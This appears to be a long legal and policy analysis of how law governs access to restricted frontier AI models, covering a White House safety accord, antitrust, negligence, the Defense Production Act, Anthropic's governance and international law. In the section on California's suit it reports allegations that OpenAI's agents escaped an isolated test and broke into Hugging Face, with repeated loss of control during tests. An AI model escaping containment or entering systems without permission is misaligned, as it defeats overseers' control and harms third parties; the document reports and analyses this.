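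Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that each signatory promised:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems without instruction;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
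- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the process and receives the reports.

Some signatories were already taking some of the Accord's steps. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Accord states that codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time", but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), warned that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and agree on standards could raise antitrust concerns.

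CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The deadlines make it easier for the public to notice a broken promise, but a company that misses one faces no stated consequence.

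The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the Accord's text. The commitments cover how a model behaves and who inside or outside the company checks it, but they do not regulate access. A signatory could meet all of them while giving a restricted model only to its investors. The Accord also does not mention the government's role in clearing partners, so the new auditors have no reason to examine that role.

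On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that no published document gives the force a role in enforcing the Accord. The force is to consult operators of critical infrastructure, among others, and reportedly has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. US hospitals and utilities could use that consultation to ask how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

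## General law that binds any company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google must obey the same business laws as a bank or a carmaker, including competition, liability, consumer protection and company law. In September 2025, while pressing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety for children, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). These laws can make a developer pay for harm and may let a judge stop a dangerous practice, but most don't give anyone the power to choose who receives a restricted model. The main exception is the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War.

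### Competition law and the refused security firm

Suppose a small firm tests hospitals' computer systems for flaws. Anthropic denies it access to a restricted model that a larger competitor has had since April 2026. The small firm loses customers and wants a court to order Anthropic to provide the model.

In the United States the firm would rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation. It would first have to show that Anthropic has lasting power over some market. Mythos Preview had no obvious substitute in April, but OpenAI and Google now offer restricted models for the same work, and open-weight models are about half a year behind. A court would probably consider Anthropic's lead too temporary to be a monopoly.

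Even a monopolist may normally choose its customers. The best-known exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up a profitable arrangement with no convincing business reason.

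The Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about a telephone company that gave competitors poor access to its network. Verizon shared the network only because a statute forced it to, so the Court rejected the claim. It placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It also warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and make judges set prices and terms, which they do badly.

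In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers California drew three conditions from these cases. The table shows how they apply to the firm that was refused access and to one that lost it.

| Condition | A firm that Anthropic never admitted | A firm that Anthropic admitted and later removed |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement | Not met | Perhaps met |
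| Its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice profit now and gain more later by excluding competition | Not met, because Anthropic can point to the risk of misuse | Probably not met, for the same reason |
| It already sells the product to similar customers | Met | Met |

Anthropic also has little to gain from weakening a security firm, since its main competitors are other model developers. The refused firm would have a better case if it could prove that one of Anthropic's partners had obtained a promise to keep competitors out, because other rules govern agreements between companies and the firm would not have to meet the *Aspen* conditions. No public evidence suggests such a promise. Judges also look past the label that a defendant prefers. *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* (Koenig, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, Live Nation and CoStar all failed to recast claims about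 locking in customers as refusal-to-deal cases.

European Union (EU) law has a similar starting point. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing access is an abuse only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting it, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no realistic actual or potential substitute. The security firm would fail the last condition because many of its competitors work without a restricted model. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Zapata Sevilla argues that competition law should force the owner of a general-purpose model to give access only if a strict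 standard is met.

A more recent case could help the security firm. Google had refused to make an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. In 2025 the Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms that a dominant company has built for other businesses as well as itself. Ibañez Colomo (2025) examines the consequences in *How Android Auto Reshapes the Law of Refusal to Deal*. The firm could argue that Anthropic opened its model to outsiders when it admitted partners. Anthropic would answer that it built a service for vetted users. The Court also accepted that a dominant company may refuse access that would endanger the security of its platform.

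Article 102 also lists treating equivalent customers differently, in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage, as an example of abuse. This fits the firm's complaint better than *Bronner* does. The firm would still have to prove first that Anthropic is dominant, but Anthropic would then have to explain why the competitor was safe to admit and the firm was not.

If the European Commission could compel access to a restricted model, it could act quickly. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants within five working days, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The order restored earlier terms of access for the length of the investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest, American Courant reported. A regulator can therefore compel access before deciding whether a company broke the law. However, Meta had previously given these rivals access, whereas Anthropic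 never supplied the security firm.

Competition law fits some other problems better. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, consider what could happen if a few firms controlled one layer of the AI industry and extended their power into others. A developer that entered the security business and then refused its models to competing security firms would raise that concern. A company that wants a model only to repair its own hospital software would usually have no competition claim, even if it badly needed the model.

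### Suing over a wide release or a withheld tool

A hospital that suffers a cyberattack could sue the developer whose model helped the attacker. The usual claim is negligence, for which the hospital would have to prove:

- that the developer owed it a duty of care, though the two had no dealings;
- that the developer was careless, for example because it ignored its own test results;
- that the attack would not have succeeded without the model;
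- that its loss is of a kind that courts compensate.

The developer could answer the third point by showing that an open-weight model would have served the attacker just as well. The best evidence of what the attacker asked would be on the developer's servers, so the hospital might have to sue to see it. On the fourth point, courts in California and many other states are reluctant to compensate financial loss in a negligence case if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

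A court would also ask whether the developer should have expected the crime. In one pending case, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman reported a user to OpenAI, which called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but allegedly did not restrict the account. The user was later arrested on charges that included communicating bomb threats. The complaint alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The hospital's case would be much stronger if the developer had ignored such a warning about somebody in its security programme than if an impostor with convincing papers had fooled it.

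Someone harmed because a developer withheld a model would find it much harder to win. Negligence law mostly concerns harm that a defendant causes, and it imposes no general duty to rescue strangers or sell to them. Even if a court recognised such a duty, the hospital would have to prove that the model would have found the particular flaw, that somebody would have written a fix, and that its own staff would have installed the fix before the attack. Evidence that Glasswing's partners disclosed more flaws on average could not prove all of this about one flaw. A developer that had found the flaw and told nobody would look worse, but US courts usually impose a duty to warn only if there was a special relationship or the defendant created the danger.

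A developer can be liable for giving the wrong user access but is almost never liable for refusing a suitable one, so its lawyers will usually prefer to approve fewer users.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over how it tests models. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a supposedly isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It adds that OpenAI reported losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times, although these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

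California makes two claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or many people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

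Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of an escape. OpenAI has said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. That may be a poor defence in California, where a statute stops developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), an article on a related suit, mentions the statute.

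OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company has published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement once for every person who received it. The proposed court order may matter more. It would make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that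 Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

Such an order would apply to production, which most of the frontier-developer laws regulate only through reports. It would not govern allocation, so OpenAI could comply fully and still choose whom to admit to Daybreak, its security programme.

Other plaintiffs want judges to act before any further harm:

- Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked in September for an order against developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.
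- Eight states sued OpenAI in October. They want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.
- Four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. They asked for an immediate ban on developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the non-profits, as private plaintiffs, must have lost money or property because of the practice, while California's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without any such loss. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups rely partly on executives' warnings of catastrophe. Those warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but to freeze five companies' research, a judge would need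 to find that the risk is serious and that a freeze is a suitable response. If any of these requests succeeds, a court will have used general law to stop production in advance.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The companies had signed the White House accord on policing themselves the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The investigation looks at unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the agency demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

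Under the FTC's statute, an act is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An act is deceptive, broadly, if it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. Refusing an applicant is hard to describe as either, because the applicant has lost only an opportunity and the developer has not lied to it.

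The FTC could, however, act against a false statement about access. OpenAI, for example, states that a purchase alone cannot guarantee a place in Daybreak. If it secretly sold places, the FTC could treat that statement as deceptive. The FTC has long protected small businesses as well as individuals from deception. Published criteria therefore give an outside agency something to enforce, but the risk of enforcement also gives a cautious company a reason to keep its criteria vague.

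The agency's usual remedy is an order that governs future conduct, with civil penalties if the company breaks it. An order could require better security or honest marketing, but it is unlikely to specify which customers get access.

An earlier FTC inquiry came closer to the question of who gets access to models. In 2024 the agency studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, which both later became Glasswing partners. But Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the new investigation concerns risks to consumers, not those partnerships.

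### What the Defense Production Act could require

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, groups its compulsory powers by how far they reach. The government can require a supplier to fill government orders first, which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary.

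The allocation power comes closest to the choice developers now make themselves about who gets access. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure and helping foreign countries with theirs. A president could try to use the allocation power to make Anthropic give a list of hospitals access to Mythos 5, or reserve the model for them.

Nobody knows whether a court would uphold that. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War but has barely used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. An order to give hospitals the existing Mythos 5 on its usual terms would therefore be easier to defend in court than an order to build something new.

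The government came closest to testing this in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act unless Anthropic dropped two contract terms barring the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth's side could argue that the same model on different terms is the same product, while Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are part of what it sells. An order to retrain the model to remove its safeguards would be harder still to justify, and Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that the result would be a fundamentally different system. An industrial policy lawyer told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*,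 2026).

According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat within days. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling concerns whom the military buys from, so it does not settle whether the government can make a developer sell to others.

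Congress had last extended the Defense Production Act only to September 2026. The administration still planned to use funding under the Act to raise fuel output in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). That suggests some of the Act survived, but the power to compel companies comes under a different part of it and may have lapsed.

The Defense Production Act can also protect companies that cooperate. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it to let munitions makers work together in ways that might otherwise break competition law, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers that wanted common rules for admitting users might seek similar protection. Each developer would then give up some discretion, but an applicant refused under the common rules might be refused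 by all of them.

### Anthropic's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Patients whose hospital runs vulnerable software could well be among the people materially affected, so directors may consider their interests even if that costs money.

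The duty leaves the directors wide discretion. Delaware's statute treats it as met if they made an informed, disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement would approve. Directors could defend a small partner list as safer or a large one as more useful. Under the same statute, directors do not owe members of the public a duty just because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

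Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the company's shares. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. At that valuation, listing would reduce the stake needed to sue from about $30 billion to $2 million, which a foundation that cared about hospitals could afford. The foundation would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible director would have made the same choice.

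Anthropic has added its own body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

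The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is not fully secure. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-member board. The trust elects three directors, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

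A determined trust could still influence access through its directors, who could ask why an investor got a model before a hospital supplier did and make management publish its reasons. One of Anthropic's new share classes, intended for strategic business partners, carries almost no votes, which limits the formal influence of an investor that also wants a model. But a refused applicant can't bring a case to the trustees, who have no duty to respond.

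OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation, under a non-profit foundation. Attorneys general can enforce a charity's purposes, and those of California and Delaware spent months in 2025 reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, which they had the power to delay. OpenAI therefore has a form of public supervision that Anthropic's trust doesn't provide, though neither attorney general has used this power to decide who gets access to a model.

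### Whether general law is enough

Most software reaches the market without anyone's permission, and few people think every new program needs a licence. Its makers still face competitors, customers and courts. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) argues, in the context of access to data, that existing US antitrust law is flexible enough to police exclusion and that early regulation would probably harm innovation. A court case also has procedural advantages over the secret White House framework, because the judge applies a known law, hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn the result.

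The table shows what each body of law could do, and when.

| Law | Compel access? | Stop a release? | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Yes, if the developer is dominant and its refusal is an abuse | Not on safety grounds | After a refusal; interim orders can come early |
| Negligence and product liability | Very unlikely | Rarely | Mostly after harm |
| State claims of unfair practice and public nuisance | Very unlikely | Perhaps, by court order | After harm, or before it if a judge accepts the risk |
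| Federal consumer protection | Very unlikely | Perhaps, in a serious case | Usually after a misleading or harmful practice begins |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by presidential order | Perhaps, by reserving supply | Before or after the developer chooses |
| Company law | Only if directors agree | Only if directors agree | Directors can act beforehand; shareholders usually sue afterwards |

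Rules that apply only after harm can still make a company take more care beforehand, because it expects to pay for the damage. That incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite, according to the non-profits' complaint, which Athrappully quotes. By thezvi's reading, the company had $131 billion on hand. Damages of either twice or ten times that amount would bankrupt it, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. This is one reason legislatures require advance approval for drugs and aircraft instead of relying on lawsuits alone.

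A developer that mistakenly refuses a firm access to a model has usually broken no law. The firm can try another developer, but that helps little in the first months of a model like Mythos Preview, before other developers have an equivalent.

Courts would rarely help in those months, even if the claim were good. The company behind the Italian charging app first asked Google for access to Android Auto in 2018, and the Court of Justice did not rule until 2025.

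## International law: duties of states, few duties of companies

Competition and company law do not help a government whose hospitals can't get a restricted model, and international law offers little help either. Treaties mostly create duties between states, and a company that chooses its customers does not normally act for a state. US officials have taken part in some of these choices since June 2026, which makes it easier to treat certain refusals as acts of the United States. The excluded government would still have to show that the United States broke a duty, and no rule now in force clearly obliges a state to share this kind of technology.

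### When a company's choice counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations (UN) body of legal experts, set out the basic rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Courts and governments accept most of the articles as existing law, even though the document is not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. The table shows how the rules of attribution apply to restricted models.

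| Article | Conduct counts as the state's if | Anthropic's choices in April 2026 | Choices since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state organ, such as a ministry, acts | No | Yes, for officials' own acts, such as the Commerce Department's letter |
| 5 | The state's law empowers a private body to exercise governmental authority, and the body acts in that role | No | Probably not, because no law gives developers such authority |
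| 8 | A person or group in fact acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | No public evidence of this | Yes, where a developer carries out an order; arguable where it follows a request |
| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | No | Not so far |

Article 5 covers delegated public power. The commission's commentary, reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, gives the example of a body that polices an area on the state's behalf. No US law gave Anthropic the job of deciding who may defend a country's power grid with Mythos, although that may look like a public function.

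Article 8 can cover companies as well as individuals. A note on an earlier draft, published by the United Nations, mentions conduct under "a specific authorization or mandate" from the state. Financial or political support is not enough to attribute conduct to the state. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that it controlled the operations in which the abuses took place.

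The government's clearance of trusted partners falls between an instruction and support. If officials clear a German hospital supplier and Anthropic still turns it away, the refusal is Anthropic's own. If Anthropic proposes the supplier and officials withhold clearance, the exclusion begins with a state organ's decision, to which Article 4 applies. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart while the government keeps the records secret. A White House official has also denied that the government approves or rejects releases, which makes it hard to argue that the United States has adopted the companies' choices as its own under Article 11.

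When a government selects who gets access, the decision can therefore be attributed to the state, but that alone does not make it a breach. If a treaty did entitle Germany to a model, the United States could not avoid responsibility by calling its review voluntary or lawful under US law, because under Article 3 international law determines whether an act is wrongful. Without such an obligation, even an openly official refusal does not breach international law.

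The refused supplier would also need its own government to take up the claim. The ICJ hears disputes only between states, and only with their consent. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case.

### Five possible sources of a duty

| Source | Binding force | Status in late 2026 | What it says about access |
|---|---|---|---|
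| Duty to prevent harm from one's territory | Binds states, though they dispute how it applies to cyber operations | Part of customary law | Nothing |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | None of their own | In use since 2011 | No right to a product; companies should assess harm and hear complaints |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Will bind states that ratify it | Not in force in October; one ratification of the five it needs | Nothing on who may obtain a model |
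| Wassenaar Arrangement | A political commitment | Operating, with about 40 states | Each state decides on its own exports |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements | Bind member states | In force, but without a working appeals body | Limits on export bans for goods; little for a customer refused a service |

The duty to prevent harm comes from the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), in which the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

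Suppose a criminal group uses a model on a server in Virginia to attack a hospital in Kenya. If US officials know about the attack and could reasonably stop it, Kenya can argue that the United States has a legal duty to do so. France, Germany and Japan are among the states that apply this duty to cyber operations. Britain and the United States have not accepted it as a binding rule for such operations. In 2015 a UN group of government experts adopted a similar commitment, but only as a voluntary norm.

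States also disagree about which intrusions violate another state's rights. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three camps. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by one state to another's networks as a violation. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government work. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position. The paper discusses intrusions by states, but the same disagreement probably affects how much harm a state must prevent.

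Even the strictest reading of the duty of prevention would not help Kenya get the model. It would give the United States a reason to monitor users, suspend accounts and perhaps restrict a dangerous model further. Kenya might argue that early access would reduce the harm, but a state can usually meet the duty in several ways, and a court is unlikely to require it to share its most capable hacking tools.

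The December discoveries in cryptography raise the harder question of whether a state that knows of such weaknesses must warn others. The ICJ faulted Albania for not warning of a danger it knew about in its own waters, but that reasoning does not transfer easily. The cryptographic weaknesses are in mathematics that systems everywhere rely on, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used them to attack another state. The United States has also announced that the weaknesses exist, though not which algorithms they affect.

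### Human rights standards for companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. They ask states to protect people from abuses by business, companies to respect human rights, and both to help provide a remedy. They create no new legal obligations, although some national laws have made parts of them compulsory.

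A company that follows the principles investigates how its business may harm people, acts on what it finds, checks whether its response worked and reports on it. It also tries not to contribute to harm by others, so a developer should ask whether a police agency that wants a hacking model would use it against journalists. Like the laws on frontier developers, the principles give a company a clearer reason to refuse a dangerous applicant than to admit a deserving one.

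The principles may be more useful on procedure. Under them, companies should set up or join a complaints process for people whom their activities may harm, and the process should be accessible, predictable and transparent. None of the access programmes lists an appeal. A hospital supplier could argue that patients face harm when a developer gives access to other companies but not to the supplier. The developer could answer that it didn't create the flaws in the hospital's software. Even if the supplier were right, the principles provide no tribunal that could order the developer to hear the complaint.

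Practical work on these standards is extending to AI. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 practitioners, policymakers and advocates met in Geneva on 8 July. They launched a project with the UN human rights office's technology programme and BSR, a business organisation, on building human rights checks into the design of AI products. The project may not affect how companies choose customers for a finished model, since that decision is separate from product design.

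### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2026) calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty intended to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The council is a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. States outside Europe can also join the convention. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

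The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth qualifying ratification, so the convention could not take effect before April 2027 even if the missing states all ratified in early December.

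The convention covers public authorities and private actors that work on their behalf. For other private actors, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other suitable measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will use its AI Act. The convention adds little for the maintainer of hospital software in an EU country, because the AI Act lets authorities take a model off the market but does not expressly let anyone order a developer to supply it.

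A state that joins the convention also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security. If the United States ratified it, officials could argue that a developer following their list of trusted partners acts on their behalf. But they would probably also argue that the list protects national security, which would again put it outside the convention.

### Wassenaar and trade law

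The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members include the United States, Russia and most EU states, but not China. They agree on lists of sensitive items by consensus, and each government controls the listed items under its own law. The founding document leaves the decision to approve or refuse an export entirely to each state.

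In 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls on software and technology connected with "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. Security researchers objected that the wording could cover ordinary work on software flaws. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The exemption shows that governments can agree to treat defensive work more leniently, but it only removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to share. It does not require any company to do so.

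A member can also control items that are not on the common lists. The United States did so in January 2025 with a rule on model weights. According to the National Law Review, the rule required a licence worldwide and set a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allied countries. The Commerce Department has not enforced the rule but never removed its text, so the department could revive it without issuing a new rule or giving any notice.

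Trade law looks more promising at first, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) bans many restrictions on exports and can apply even to pressure that officials describe as voluntary. In the 1980s, Japan's trade ministry monitored the prices at which Japanese companies exported computer chips and urged them not to sell below cost. Japan argued that the companies were free to ignore this guidance. But in *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a GATT panel found that this was a government restriction on exports, because the companies had strong enough reasons to comply and the system depended on government action. A similar argument could apply to the US review of frontier models.

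This ban covers goods, but a customer who uses a model over the internet is normally buying a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell into a member's market. It contains little about members that stop their own companies from serving foreign customers. WTO law applies even less to a purely private refusal. Anthropic's decision to exclude companies with majority Chinese ownership is not a government measure unless officials were behind it.

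A state that got past these obstacles would still face the security exceptions. Both agreements let members take action they consider necessary to protect essential security interests in certain situations, such as an emergency in international relations. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it, and then accepted Russia's defence. The United States insists that each state alone judges its own security. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses before a panel can file an appeal with no one to decide it.

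### Whether a right of access should exist

Fried describes a growing view in Washington that a government exercises its sovereign responsibility when it limits the spread of a model that adversaries could misuse or copy. On this view, an excluded state has lost nothing that belonged to it. States have long kept weapons, satellite technology and codebreaking methods to themselves, and any country is free to do so. France, for example, could restrict exports of a French model on the same grounds.

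The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights comes closest to a general right of access, because it recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. It mentions no particular technology, so a court could hardly derive from it a right to use another country's best hacking model.

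States can write a more specific right into a treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful uses. No such bargain exists for AI, and one would be harder to design. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can also help someone attack it, and the user's purpose may not be clear in advance.

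There is a good case against giving every state a right of access. Hostile governments and those with poor security would have it too, and a single careless recipient could expose everyone else. Developers might also keep more of their models secret if announcing one meant having to share it.

These objections are less convincing when a government withdraws access that a foreign hospital already relies on. The hospital may have rebuilt its work around the model and had no time to prepare for losing it. A rule requiring notice, reasons and a short transition would burden the supplying state much less than a duty to share. Officials would still want an exception for emergencies, and by their account the June order was an emergency measure.

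### Bargaining and home-grown models

Excluded states have no legal claim to access, so they have negotiated for it. Their first talks were often with companies. For example, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent months seeking access from Anthropic. After 12 June, governments also had to persuade the US government.

The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large democratic economies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. The National Law Review reports that President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies and the economies that rely on them would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight. He accepted that the models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He wanted democracies to cooperate and keep advanced systems from authoritarian governments. Access would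 still be selective under that approach, but France would be among the countries that had it.

Some delegations discussed trusted-partner status for countries and companies with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect critical infrastructure. The summit ended without an agreement on access. Clubic also cites a Financial Times report that organisations in France, Germany, India and Japan were among those using Mythos before the order, so some of these governments were trying to regain access for their countries.

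The loss also affected Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is not binding. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports from a closed meeting of experts in July that many of the 24 signatories wanted reassurance about continued access to US frontier models. Countries that supply minerals or energy may have some bargaining power. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, urges Australia to use its minerals and energy to bargain, because it sees no recourse when a foreign government withdraws a model.

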